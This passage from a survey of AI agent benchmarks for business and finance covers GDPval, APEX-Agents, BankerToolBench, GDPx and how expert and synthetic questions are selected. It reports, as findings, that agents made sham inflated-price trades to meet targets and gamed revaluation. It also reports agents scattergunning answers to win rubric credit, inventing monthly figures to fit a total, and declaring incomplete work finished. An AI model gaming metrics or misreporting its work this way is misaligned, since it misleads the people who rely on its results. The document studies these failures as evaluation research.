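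On the first day, Astra proposed that the two companies sell each other 30 kg of roasted coffee at $1,000 a kilogram, dozens of times what consumers would pay. Each company would book $30,000 of revenue and end up with as much coffee as before. Claude Sonnet 5.5 refused because the revenue would have no economic substance, but other models often agreed.

A profit target of $8,000 led to a subtler version. In one run, each company sold the other a kilogram of unroasted coffee for $12,000. One company had paid $7 for the kilogram it sold, so it recorded a profit of $11,993. The kilogram it bought counted as stock worth $12,000, which would become a cost only when the company used or sold it. Both companies therefore reported almost $12,000 of profit, although the swap had made neither of them richer.

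The simulator can prevent this by revaluing all stock at market prices at the end, as it does in the main 90-day test. The table shows how many of three runs included such a trade:

| Model running the other roaster | Revenue target | Profit target, no revaluation | Profit target, with revaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 | 1 | 0 |
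| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Revaluation did not completely solve the problem. Two Astra agents learned to stop selling their best coffee to retailers near the end and instead sell it to each other at the highest price the revaluation allowed.

These results are good evidence that a badly written target can produce sham trades between agents, but weaker evidence that Astra would defraud real investors. In one message, Astra discussed what "the score recognizes", which suggests that it was treating the exercise as a game with scoring rules. One sentence warning of an audit or prohibiting fraud stopped the trades at inflated prices, and no tested model traded with the rival roaster in the main test, which had no target. Astra was also one of the two agents in every run with a target, so the experiment doesn't show whether the other models would have suggested such a trade themselves.

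### Simulated interviews

*EnterpriseBench* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can find out what a consulting client hasn't mentioned. It turns 423 practice cases for consulting-firm job interviews into conversations. The agent sees only the client's opening problem, and a language model playing the interviewer has the remaining facts. If the client's profits are falling, for example, the agent might have to ask about costs before it learns that a supplier has raised its prices.

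Here a program can't compute the outcome, so an LLM judge marks the conversation on structure, calculation, business sense and communication. Yang and colleagues had three people mark each of 500 transcripts, and the judge's scores correlated with theirs at 0.89. In a smaller check on 20 cases, people gave lower marks than the judge did, especially for calculation and communication. The judge therefore seems a fair substitute for human markers, if a little generous. Neither check shows that the simulated interviewer behaves like a real client, who might be vague, defensive or wrong.

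EnterpriseBench also contains two simulations that compute the outcomes of an agent's decisions. One is the Beer Game, a decades-old teaching exercise in which the agent runs a shop, orders stock that arrives late, and pays for both shortages and surpluses. In the other, the agent chooses a services company's staff, risk level and projects, and a program then simulates the results.

Yang and colleagues compared nine ways of organising an agent around the same model, such as giving it a memory or having several copies discuss the problem. In the Beer Game, discussion led to the lowest costs of the nine with DeepSeek-V3 but the highest with GPT-4.1. Success on ordinary questions also didn't reliably predict success in the simulations. With GPT-4.1, the method that did best on easy calculation questions earned the least of the nine in the services company, 2.9 million compared with 8.16 million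 for the best method.

### Learning the simulator instead of the business

The main objection to all these tests is that an agent can do well by learning how the simulator works, without learning anything about business. The simple program in the start-up simulation shows that this is possible. It sets fixed prices, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts computing capacity to recent use. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for it and reported the best, which beat every agent. The comparison was unfair because the agents had no chance to practise. But an AI developer could let a model practise during training, and the model's score would rise whether or not it got better at running companies.

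Models could also learn from published material. Chen and colleagues used one random seed for all the main runs and released full records of what the agents did, so later models may have read about this market, though a new seed would help. EconEvals can generate new instances, which stops a model from memorising answers but not from learning, for example, that its prices always drift in one of two patterns.

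Business students have written about the Back Bay Battery simulation for years. When Allen and McDonald asked six models how to win it, four gave accurate descriptions. They therefore renamed the company, its products and its markets, and rewrote the introduction. None of the six models could give useful advice about a simulation with the new name, "EnergyCo". But this check tested only whether the models knew the invented name, not whether they would recognise the case from its full description.

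Renaming also doesn't change the designers' assumptions about business. Back Bay Battery rewards early investment in the new technology because it was built to teach players to invest early. Real companies sometimes back new technologies that never work, and in those cases GPT-5's caution would have been right. A fairer test of judgement would include versions in which the supercapacitor fails, with early signs that a careful player could spot.

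The makers' other checks mostly concern robustness. The start-up simulation became much easier when Chen and colleagues removed the competitor, as it should. Allen and McDonald found a similar pattern when they switched off the rule that lets their simulation fire a player. Explicit rules also prevent a problem that Chen and colleagues describe in Vending-Bench, where a supplier played by a language model can reward an agent for unrealistic promises. These are good reasons to trust that the scores reflect what happened in the simulation, but they don't show that a high scorer would run a real company well. The start-up simulation leaves out fundraising, security and legal compliance, and reduces the whole product to a quality score.

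Two of these simulators rank GPT-5 and GPT-4o in opposite order, which suggests that they don't both measure a general talent for business. GPT-5 scored 90.5 on the hardest scheduling problems in EconEvals and GPT-4o scored 3.2, but in Back Bay Battery GPT-4o beat the average MBA student and GPT-5 did not. The two tests differ in length, feedback and how clearly they state the goal, and any of these differences could explain the reversal. A company that wants an agent to schedule staff would learn little from the agent's score at running a simulated battery company.

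## Can agents produce finished professional documents?

Junior bankers and consultants mostly hand in files, such as a spreadsheet that values a company or a slide deck for a client. Several benchmarks now test this work directly by giving the agent a request and a set of materials and requiring it to return a usable file.

A file is harder to get right and to grade than a short answer. A valuation spreadsheet can show the correct value and still be useless. If the agent typed in the value instead of writing a formula, for example, the value won't update when a banker changes the growth rate. An LLM judge that reads only the text extracted from the file can miss this, because extraction can replace formulas with their results.

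### GDPval: a comparison with a professional's version

OpenAI's GDPval has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Patwardhan and colleagues chose occupations with high total pay and mostly digital work from the largest sectors of the US economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on work they had done. A task takes about seven hours on average and comes with up to 38 files. OpenAI has published 220 of the tasks, five per occupation, and the main results cover only these, so a score for financial analysts alone would rest on five tasks.

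Graders compare each model's output with a professional's version in a blind comparison that takes over an hour on average. Three graders mark each of a model's three attempts at a task, making nine comparisons. The blinding is imperfect, since OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Two human experts gave the same verdict only 71% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.1 had the best GDPval result in 2025, with a win-or-tie rate of 47.6%. By February 2026 the best rate was 74%. GPT-6 Astra is one of the strongest models, but OpenAI reported no GDPval result for it, according to an October 2026 article in EconoTimes. The company still uses the benchmark in *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), which links larger gains on GDPval to faster growth in business use of OpenAI's advanced models.

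In the 2025 tests, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they hadn't followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had serious formatting errors. The prompt that made GPT-5 check its files removed the squares but left serious errors in 64% of the PowerPoint files, and it raised GPT-5's win rate by only five points.

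Patwardhan and colleagues also consider whether trying a model first would save a professional time. In their simplest scenario, the professional checks one output and does the whole job personally if it isn't good enough. If the job takes *h* hours, checking takes *c* hours and a share *p* of outputs are good enough, the average time is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*h*.

If a job takes a professional seven hours, checking a model's attempt takes one hour, and the model succeeds half the time, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours. Trying the model saves time on average whenever its success rate *p* is greater than *c*/*h*, the checking time divided by the job time, which is only 14% here. A model can therefore be worth trying long before it matches a professional. But this holds only if the professional catches every bad output, and a missed one could do far more harm than the saved hours are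 worth.

The GDPval setting is also easier than most office work. The prompt contains the full context, and no task requires the agent to talk to anyone or use a company's own software. When Patwardhan and colleagues left out some of the context, the models did worse.

### APEX-Agents: an answer somewhere in the folder

To build APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues had teams of professionals role-play client projects for 5 to 10 days. One person played the client while the others exchanged emails, did research and wrote the deliverables. The 33 projects produced an average of 166 files each, most of them irrelevant to any given task. The agent can use nine applications, including mail, chat and spreadsheets, but can't search the web.

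In one task, the agent has to reply with a company's price-to-earnings ratio, using the share price from a valuation model and the earnings per share from the annual accounts of a particular date. The calculation is one division, so nearly all the work is in finding the right two numbers.

Most of the benchmark is therefore question answering, though in a realistic setting. Of the 58 tasks that end in a file, 30 involve a spreadsheet, 22 a document and only 6 a presentation. The three best agents scored 5 to 7 points lower on these tasks than on those that end in a message.

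#### What changed in version 1.1

The best pass@1 was 24.0% in January 2026, from Gemini 3 Flash, and about 30% by February. In September, Mercor, the company behind the benchmark, released version 1.1, on which Claude Fable 5.1 scored 68.6%. By late September, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 first with 75.5%, and it has since listed Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4%.

Version 1.1 is a different test, so these figures don't form a single trend. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) say they kept 80 tasks per profession, half the original number, and had experts audit them three times. They added missing information to the project's emails and files where a task had been ambiguous, and the instructions now tell the agent to look there. They say the clearer tasks raised scores overall.

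Other changes lowered scores. The old rubrics checked only whether an answer included the correct information, so agents had started to give several answers at once. For example, an agent asked to value a company might calculate one value from the average of some comparable figures and another from the median, and get the point if either matched. Bennett and colleagues call this "scattergunning". The new judge gives such answers zero, which cut some older models' pass@1 by more than 20%. It also rejects more correct answers than a simpler judge would (8.0% compared with 5.3%). The agent is also now limited to 100 steps instead of 250, according to the running instructions from Mercor (2026).

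Some of the improvement is real. Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* gives later results for the original 480 tasks, on a leaderboard ranked by partial credit. GPT-6 Astra had the best scores in law (67.9%) and consulting (67.3%), and Claude Fable 5.1 had the best score in investment banking (55.7%). A model that matched all three would average 63.6%. In January, the best partial-credit score was 39.5%.

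Scattergunning and contamination may both have inflated the later scores. Contamination was possible because Vidgen and colleagues had published the tasks with their rubrics and reference answers. Mercor also changed the software, adding financial-data tools in July. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) warns that its APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with those on the public leaderboard, which uses newer software and the highest reasoning settings. Running Gemini 3 Flash on version 1.1 would show how much of the rise came from the new version.

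In version 1.1, agents also differed in how often they searched the project's emails and messages. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 93.1% of its runs, while Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in only about 15%. Searching gave Kimi K3 a gain of 29.7% in pass@1, so it could evidently use a client's stated preferences but seldom looked for them. Results are also less predictable because the same agent may search on one attempt and not on the next. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, solving 56.3% of the tasks in all four attempts.

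### BankerToolBench: the whole job

*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) gives agents much larger jobs. Its 100 tasks take a banker 5 hours on average and up to 21. Investment bankers based them on requests they had received at work, and a survey of 193 bankers determined the mix of tasks. GDPval doesn't cover investment banking, and the banking tasks in APEX-Agents take less than an hour and a half on average.

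One type of task is to model a leveraged buyout, in which a buyer pays for a company largely with borrowed money. The agent has to collect the company's accounts, project its cash flows, decide how much of the price to borrow, calculate the buyer's return, and show how that return changes under different assumptions. It then has to present this in a spreadsheet that a client could read. It can use a market-data service and company filings, but only those available on the date of the original request.

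The rubrics average about 150 criteria, each worth 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. The judge is an agent that can open the files and check whether a cell contains a working formula. It agreed with the bankers on 88.2% of marks, slightly more often than the bankers agreed with one another (84.6%).

Lau and colleagues tested nine models in April 2026 or earlier. The best, GPT-5.4, looks very different depending on the standard:

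| Standard | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Share of rubric points earned | slightly over half |
| Acceptable after light edits at most | 16% of tasks |
| Acceptable in all three attempts | 13% of tasks |
| Meets every critical criterion | 2% of tasks |
| Rated by bankers as ready to send | 0% |

The 16% and the 2% can both be true if some critical errors are quick to fix, such as a single wrong figure. They seem to conflict because the bankers had confirmed that failing any critical criterion would make a document unfit for a client. Lau and colleagues estimated the 16% by finding a rubric score that separated the outputs bankers liked from the rest, then counting how many outputs exceeded it.

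Under the simple GDPval scenario, trying GPT-5.4 first would not save time if only 16% of its outputs are good enough. For a job that takes five hours and a check that takes one, the average would be 1 + 0.84 × 5 = 5.2 hours. At least 20% of the outputs would have to be good enough to break even. This estimate is too pessimistic for a banker who repairs a flawed draft instead of discarding it, and newer models would presumably do better.

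#### How the files came to disagree

A company's revenue may appear in a spreadsheet, on several slides and in a memo, and the figures can become inconsistent if the agent writes each of these separately. In one sales document, an agent gave revenue for the last twelve months as $189.5 billion on one slide and revenue for 2025 as $201.0 billion in a table on the next. Even if the two figures covered different periods, a client would want the difference explained.

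Some contradictions are harder to see. In a merger model, the GPT-5.4 agent had to include $75M of cost savings from combining two companies. It added them to revenue instead of subtracting them from costs. Suppose the combined company has revenue of $1,000M and costs of $800M before the savings:

| | Correct | The agent's method |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1,000M | $1,075M |
| Costs | $725M | $800M |
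| Profit | $275M | $275M |
| Profit margin | 27.5% | 25.6% |

The profit is right, so checking only the final figure would not reveal the error. But revenue and the profit margin are wrong, and so is any valuation based on a multiple of revenue. If the agent then takes revenue from the original accounts for its slides, the slides will contradict the spreadsheet.

Claude Opus 4.6 produced better-looking documents than the other models, but it typed in most of the key values in its spreadsheets instead of calculating them with formulas. If a banker changes the purchase price in such a file, the return stays the same, and no warning appears that the two figures no longer match.

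Lau and colleagues emphasize consistency between files as an obstacle, but it was one of GPT-5.4's better categories. The model scored 66% on consistency, 57% on technical correctness and 53% on transparency, which includes naming sources and stating assumptions. Errors were therefore a bigger problem than contradictions, although a client is more likely to notice a contradiction.

GPT-5.4's failures appear to have more basic causes, based on the records of its runs. Lau and colleagues classified 41% of them as faulty code or formulas, 27% as reasoning errors, 18% as giving up on finding data and 13% as making up figures. In one run, the agent sent the same request for a company filing more than ten times. Each error message suggested a way to list the available filings, but the agent never tried it and eventually declared the task complete with data missing.

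A bank could fix part of the problem itself, since scores rose significantly when the bankers added professional knowledge and layout instructions to their requests. Changing the harness made much less difference. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 53% in all three harnesses that Lau and colleagues tried, and GPT-5.2 scored between 54.5% and 56.7%.

Longer jobs are still difficult for newer models. *DeepFinance* had agents work with an average of 19 files per task and graded their output, process and judgement against an average of 84 criteria. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 57.6%, but the difference between its score and the next three was not statistically significant.

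### GDPx and its finance tasks

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, released GDPx in November 2026. It has 206 tasks in eleven fields, including finance, law, chip design and biology. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, and left out others, such as government and insurance. They consider GDPval "woefully inadequate" for current models and criticise developers for still reporting it and derivatives such as GDPval-AA.

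Claude Opus 5.5 led the leaderboard on SemiAnalysis' *GDPx* at launch, with 12.0%. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%.

The finance results were far worse than those averages. At launch, almost every model scored exactly zero in finance, and likewise in law. Both fields use pass-or-fail marking by default, so a nearly finished analysis could receive the same zero as a worthless one. Kan and colleagues switch to partial credit when they want to tell models apart in these fields. The finance result also probably rests on few tasks, since the 206 tasks average only about 19 per field.

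Another reason the overall score is a poor guide to finance is that some models have safety filters that block their work on cybersecurity, biology and alignment. This lowers their average but matters little to a bank.

### CEO Bench and Agents' Last Exam

Turing, which builds datasets for testing and training AI, invented a company for its CEO Bench. The company, Cirrus Sleep, sells sleep products online, and more than 1,100 files cover its first year of business. Turing deliberately made some of the files conflict. For example, the accounts and the online shop's records give different numbers of orders, and the agent has to work out which number the task requires.

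*Introducing CEO Bench* (Weichsel, 2026) reports results for 40 of the more than 500 tasks, with one run for each of six models. The best model, GPT-5.6 Terra, averaged 41.3 out of 100, and on half the tasks no model reached 50. One model needed monthly customer numbers that didn't exist, so it made up a smooth series that added up to the correct annual total, and checking only the total would not have revealed this.

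*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) covers more occupations, with over 1,000 tasks from 55 fields and contributions from more than 250 experts. On its hardest tier, agents fully passed less than 1% of the tasks on average. That average includes both weak and strong systems, so it doesn't show how well the best agent did.

### Why the scores are so far apart

| Benchmark | What the score counts | Score in 2026 |
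|---|---|---|
| APEX-Agents 1.1 | tasks on which the agent meets every criterion | 82.4% |
| GDPval | outputs at least as good as a professional's | 74% (February) |
| DeepFinance | criteria met | 57.6% |
| CEO Bench | average rubric score | 41.3% |
| GDPx, all fields | average over eleven fields | 19.3% |
| BankerToolBench | outputs that need light edits at most | 16% |
| Agents' Last Exam, hardest tier | tasks fully passed, average of all systems | under 1% |

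Better models explain only a small part of this range. Gemini 4 Argon scored 82.4% on APEX-Agents 1.1 but 7.3% on GDPx, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 75.5% and 8.2% on the same benchmarks.

Much of the variation in scores comes from how benchmarks define success. GPT-5.4 earned over half the points on BankerToolBench, but bankers rated none of its outputs as ready to send. In the original APEX-Agents test, Gemini 3 Flash scored 39.5% with partial credit, fully solved 24.0% of the tasks on a single attempt, and solved 13.4% in every one of eight attempts.

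When an agent has to meet every criterion to pass a task, the number of criteria also matters. An APEX-Agents task originally had about 4 criteria, and a BankerToolBench task has about 150. An agent that failed one criterion in a hundred would fail about 1 APEX-Agents task in 25, but it would fail one or two criteria on a typical BankerToolBench task.

GDPval's main results compare the agent's work with one professional's version, which may have faults of its own, instead of scoring it against a checklist. The agent only has to do as well as that professional. The bankers who rated the BankerToolBench outputs used a stricter standard, whether they would send the document to their boss. An AI's slide deck could easily be better than a colleague's first draft and still not be ready to send. If bankers rated human first drafts blind on the same scale, the results would show how much of the gap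 between the two benchmarks' results comes from the standard and how much from the AI.

Benchmark makers also decide how hard the tasks should be. Kan and colleagues discuss the expertise needed to write tasks that leading models solve less than 20% of the time, so low scores on GDPx are partly a design choice, and a score of 12% doesn't mean AI can do 12% of the work in those fields. Lau and colleagues tried to match the ordinary work of junior bankers, which makes the low pass rate they found more worrying for a bank, even though the models they tested are now old.

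The benchmarks also differ in how much the agent has to find out for itself. GDPval prompts include all the context, while an agent in APEX-Agents 1.1 may have to find the client's preferences in an old email. A BankerToolBench agent gets a little more guidance than a junior banker would, but still has to know many of the profession's conventions. A bank could therefore get better results than those on BankerToolBench by writing its conventions down. Agents are likely to do worse than they did on GDPval when a manager forwards them a two-line email with no context.

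## How do experts write the questions, and what does that select for?

GDPx is one of the expert-written benchmarks whose makers wanted hard tasks, so a low score on such a test can reflect how those makers picked the questions as well as what the agent can't do.

### From recruitment to release

According to Wang and colleagues, 52 finance professionals wrote the 928 questions in Rogo's BigFinanceBench between September 2025 and March 2026, an average of 18 each. Rogo recruited the writers through a staffing company and through contacts in banking, private equity and MBA programmes. Most were current or former investment bankers or private-equity investors, and most were based in the US.

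Question writers tried each question on existing AI systems before submitting it. A question qualified only if Rogo's own research agent and at least one of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini got it wrong, and the writer had to record how the systems failed. Reviewers then accepted questions that were hard because they required specialist knowledge, such as how to value Ford without its lending business, and rejected those that were hard only because they repeated an easy look-up for many companies.

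Each question also needed a single answer that wouldn't change over time. The Udemy question meets this standard, since it specifies the quarter, the $25M from new customers and the rounding. The Dayforce question doesn't, because it asks about "last year". The reference answer is for 2024, but an agent that takes the test in 2026 could reasonably look up 2025.

The author then wrote a reference answer and a rubric. Five rules applied to each line of the rubric:

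- binary: a judge can mark it yes or no
- precise: it gives an exact value and date, such as Udemy's ARR in the third quarter of 2025
- atomic: it covers one thing, so the formula for Udemy's retained ARR and the result are on separate lines
- self-contained: a judge can mark it without reading the other lines
- weighted: it carries 1 to 10 points, with a substantial share for the final answer

Rubric authors were to include a step only if they thought at least 95 out of 100 finance experts would expect it in a perfect answer, but nobody tested whether that many would. One line of the Dayforce rubric gives a point for noticing $1.0M of fees for borrowing against customers' unpaid bills, and it is hard to believe that 95 out of 100 experts would expect that in an answer about software costs.

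One of 12 reviewers then redid the calculation and checked the rubric, and the author revised the item until both agreed. The logs contain substantive feedback or edits for 748 items (81%). The true share is probably higher, because people often replaced a long exchange with "looks good" once they had settled it. But one reviewer checked more than a quarter of the items, so that person's judgement had a lot of influence. Small errors survived the review. For example, one line of the Udemy rubric is printed with two different point values, and only the higher one, 3, fits the stated total of 32.

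The 50 items that Rogo published have a similar mix of topics and difficulty to the full set. The ten tested models rank in the same order on both sets, except for one pair that swaps places.

### Three other routes

| Benchmark | Source of the tasks | Role of AI models in selection | Human checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigFinanceBench | questions that experts wrote | two systems had to fail | a second expert redid every calculation |
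| GDPval | experts' own occupations | flagged errors and very simple tasks | at least three reviews per task |
| APEX-Agents | role-played projects | authors revised tasks after seeing models' answers | other experts redid 96 of the 480 tasks |
| Hedge-Bench | recorded calls between analysts | not specified | two reviewers judged quality |

GDPval puts more emphasis on covering typical work. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied. The chosen professionals matched each task to the US Department of Labor's list of what people in that occupation do, and experts gave the tasks an average rating of 4.4 out of 5 for how representative they were. OpenAI's models flagged tasks that looked like five minutes' work, but the experts made the final decision. Patwardhan and colleagues describe no rule that a model had to fail a task for it to be included, which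 is probably one reason GDPval's scores were closer to professional standards from the start.

For APEX-Agents, Vidgen and colleagues first surveyed 227 professionals about how they spend their time. When the experts wrote tasks, they could see answers from GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro and revise the tasks to make them harder. Brand and Burnham say it is unclear how much this made the tasks unrepresentative of real work. Other experts then did 96 of the tasks from scratch and found minor problems in 10% of them. Vidgen and colleagues applied the fixes to the rest of the set, but Mercor still had to correct ambiguities for version 1.1.

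Hedge-Bench started with the most natural material, calls in which analysts discussed companies as part of their own research. But Cho and colleagues kept only 102 of the 5,112 tasks they had made from these calls, or 2%. They chose tasks based on their own assessment of difficulty and the reviewers' assessment of quality, but didn't explain how they measured difficulty. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how agents would do on an ordinary conversation between analysts.

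### Keeping the questions that models fail

Adversarial selection means choosing or rewriting questions so that existing models get them wrong. Suppose a bank collects 100 questions from an ordinary week and tries them on two models, A and B. Each answers 70 correctly, but not the same 70. The bank then keeps only the questions that A got wrong:

| Who answered correctly | All questions | Questions kept |
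|---|---|---|
| Both models | 55 | 0 |
| Only A | 15 | 0 |
| Only B | 15 | 15 |
| Neither | 15 | 15 |
| A's score | 70% | 0% |
| B's score | 70% | 50% |

The bank's work hasn't changed and neither model has got worse, but both scores have fallen and A now looks useless. In practice, A's answers vary, so it would probably get some of these questions right on a second attempt, and the effect would be less extreme.

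Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured the effect with 18 language models in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. In one of their tests, a model has to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Most models scored 80–90% on the full set. After a filter based on one of the strongest models removed the easy questions, none scored above 45%, not far above chance. The models' ranking depended on which one served as the filter, and models did especially badly when the filter used the same underlying model.

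The filter also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A model may "fail" a question because the official answer is debatable, and an author looking for failures will keep that question unless a reviewer objects. The models were small and the questions short, so the size of these effects may differ for financial research.

A milder filter can be fairly harmless. In *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) started with 2,665 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in Taiwan and kept the 1,696 that at least one of seven models got wrong. To check for unfairness, they repeated the selection with six models and tested the one left out. The excluded models' scores fell by 8 to 16 points, but the ranking stayed the same. Models of middling ability scored within about 3 points of the average for those used in the filter. BigFinanceBench used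 a stricter filter, so these results offer only limited reassurance about it.

The evidence from business benchmarks is less clear. In APEX-Agents, the three models that task writers used to make tasks harder all scored about 18%, while Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2, which they didn't use, scored 24% and 23%. Being used this way may have lowered the first three models' scores, especially since Flash is a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro. But Flash and GPT-5.2 were also newer, which could explain their higher scores, and Grok 4, which the task writers didn't use either, scored only 15%.

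*APEX-Accounting* is a set of 160 bookkeeping tasks from Mercor and the finance-software company Ramp. Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) selected tasks from fictional companies on which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored badly. They accept that this may have lowered the scores of these models and others in their families, but doubt that it determined the ranking, because the newer Claude Fable 5 came first and GPT-5.6 Sol third. This suggests that any penalty was not large, but even a small one could have decided second place, because GPT-5.6 Sol was only 1.1 points behind Muse Spark 1.1, and no model from Muse Spark's family was used to select the tasks.

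*EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), a European benchmark, involved the most intensive rewriting. Its 47 experts wrote 413 questions about management decisions and had to revise each one until Claude Haiku 4.5 met no more than 60% of the question's checklist, which took about 30 attempts on average. They could also change the checklist, so some questions may seem harder only because their checklists ended up including fewer of the points a model would naturally make.

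Claude Fable 5 did best overall but fell to second place on the questions that were hardest for Haiku. This drop is consistent with a penalty for models related to Haiku, but one change in rank is weak evidence.

Arnal and colleagues also had the experts who wrote 33 of the questions write ideal answers to them. These answers met 94.9% of the checklist points, compared with 61.9% for Fable 5 on the full set, partly because the same experts had written the checklists. The scores for general quality were much closer, at 4.33 out of 5 for the experts and 4.14 for Fable 5. Other experts preferred the human answer to all six models' answers in 74% of blind rankings, so the human advantage seems real but smaller than the gap in checklist scores.

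### What expertise adds

Experts know conventions that a question doesn't mention. One BigFinanceBench question is how much Spotify's executives would receive if a buyer offered $800 a share. The rubric gives 3 points for deducting what the executives would pay to exercise their share options. For example, an executive with options to buy 100,000 shares at $300 each would gain $50M, not $80M. The rubric also gives a point for realising that Daniel Ek, who was about to step down as chief executive, would get no severance pay. A writer without this background could easily have produced the wrong reference answer.

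Experts also know which mistakes matter. In one public APEX-Accounting task, an agent has to check how a law firm recorded costs it had paid for clients. Muse Spark 1.1 found $2,950 of mislabeled costs, an error that had no effect on the accounts. But it missed $23,500 of lawyers' fees that the firm had recorded as an expense instead of an asset. The task's author had planted the second error because an accountant would need to catch it.

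The need for reliable marking limits how much of this knowledge a benchmark can test. BigFinanceBench required its question writers to state any assumption that wasn't obvious, and GDPval leaves out tasks that depend on extensive tacit knowledge. APEX-Accounting includes planted contradictions in the companies' files, but its makers kept a list of every one. Real clients' files contain contradictions that nobody has listed, and sometimes no one knows which figure is right.

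### What it costs

Wang and colleagues say only that their experts received competitive hourly rates, and Brand and Burnham could not establish what task writers earned for GDPval or APEX-Agents. Brand and Burnham do report pay for the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of freelance projects such as animations and interior designs. Its makers paid freelancers an average of $41 for a sample of old work that had cost the original clients about $600. New tasks would presumably cost much more. GDPval's published average of $398 per public task is the estimated wage cost of doing the work, not what OpenAI paid for the question.

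Expert grading adds to the cost. For EuroExec, two experts each spent about 5 hours per question grading the six models' answers, for a total of more than 4,000 hours. At an assumed $100 an hour, grading costs about $1,000 per question, excluding the cost of writing it.

The expense of expert-written questions keeps many sets small, but even a small set can be enough to rank models. Arnal and colleagues estimate that they could have established their ranking with 100 to 150 of their questions. But more precise scores don't make up for kinds of work that a set leaves out, such as tax and audit in APEX-Accounting.

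Experts also disagree. When two specialists in the same field ranked the same EuroExec answers, they agreed on the order of only about two thirds of the pairs, compared with the half expected by chance. Averaging over hundreds of questions removes much of this noise, but a checklist written by one author still applies that author's priorities to every model's attempt.

Questions can go out of date, and they can become easier for models even sooner. According to Brand and Burnham, about 5% of GDPval's tasks assume a date that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025 as if it were still to come, but an agent with web access can now look up what happened. Huang and colleagues chose their Taiwan questions so that the seven models used in the filter would score between 47% and 75%, but within six weeks the best model on their leaderboard had reached 91.6%.

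Most of these sets also focus on the US. BigFinanceBench mainly covers US-listed companies, GDPval's occupations come from US economic data, and the companies in APEX-Accounting all follow US accounting rules. EuroExec is an exception, with questions that depend on local practice, such as consulting a works council (a body that represents employees) before a personnel decision in Germany. Its graders rated the models relatively well on local rules and worst on reasoning, so the US focus may distort results less than expected, at least for Europe.

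### Who gains from a low score

Many benchmark makers have a commercial interest in the results. Mercor supplies experts to AI developers, Rogo sells AI tools for financial research, and OpenAI sells some of the models that GDPval tests. Trata holds perpetual licences to its analysts' conversations. Cho and colleagues argue that other available data are not good enough for leading AI developers to train on, and Benchek and colleagues expect progress to come mainly from training on accounting. Low scores strengthen both arguments, and both companies could profit from demand for such data. Rogo may also use its questions to train models, since Wang and colleagues write that approved items entered a "training pool".

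These interests don't make the results wrong, and some results went against them. A Claude model beat OpenAI's models in the first GDPval results. A harness modelled on Ramp's system raised scores on APEX-Accounting by only 1.2 points on average.

Anyone can look for bad questions in the original APEX-Agents tasks or in Hedge-Bench, which Trata published with its grading software. But Mercor has published only 10 practice tasks for APEX-Accounting and runs the main test itself on request. Readers can see the problem with the Dayforce question only because Wang and colleagues printed it, and outsiders can't check most of the other BigFinanceBench items.

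Outside replication also has limits. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version of GDPval on the 220 public tasks. A language model compares the AI systems' outputs only with one another and never with the professionals' work, so the results can test OpenAI's ranking of the models but not its claim about how close they are to human experts.

Rerunning a benchmark also can't correct for adversarial selection, because the new run uses the same selected questions. Publishing scores on the rejected questions would help more. Trata, for example, could run the same agents on 102 tasks drawn at random from its 5,112 and report both results.

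## How are synthetic questions made, and what do they guarantee?

Language models can write questions far more cheaply than experts can. In *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026) generated 1,854 questions on finance and machine learning for $515, or about 28 cents each.

Each question also needs a correct answer to mark against. The three main methods get it from different places:

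- **Templates:** a program solves a formula, with new numbers each time.
- **Documents:** a language model extracts the answer from a published text.
- **Job descriptions:** a language model writes both an exam for a work task and its answer key.

Simulators are a fourth method, in which a program calculates the result of whatever the agent decides.

### Templates

In *STEER*, Raman, Amouyal and colleagues (2024) tested whether models make economically rational choices. They divided rationality into 64 elements, such as ignoring money that has been spent and can't be recovered. For 49 of these, they wrote example questions and instructions, which GPT-4 Turbo used to write 24,500 new questions. The questions varied in difficulty and in setting, from finance to medicine. People checked a tenth of them and judged 98.54% of that sample valid. If that rate holds for the whole set, about 360 questions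 are invalid, most of them among those nobody checked.

In the follow-up, STEER-ME, GPT-4o only rewrote templates that Raman and colleagues had made by hand. It adapted each one to up to ten subject areas and five perspectives, such as "I" or "she", but kept the placeholders for numbers, such as {price}. It sometimes changed the economic meaning, so the researchers hand-checked every rewrite for a new subject area. GPT-4o then made further variants with different objects and wording. Finally, a program filled each template with 20 sets of random numbers and solved the resulting questions.

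Here is an invented example. At a price of *P* dollars, buyers want *a* − *bP* units a week and sellers offer *c* + *dP*. What price makes the two quantities equal? Setting *a* − *bP* = *c* + *dP* gives

*P* = (*a* − *c*) ÷ (*b* + *d*).

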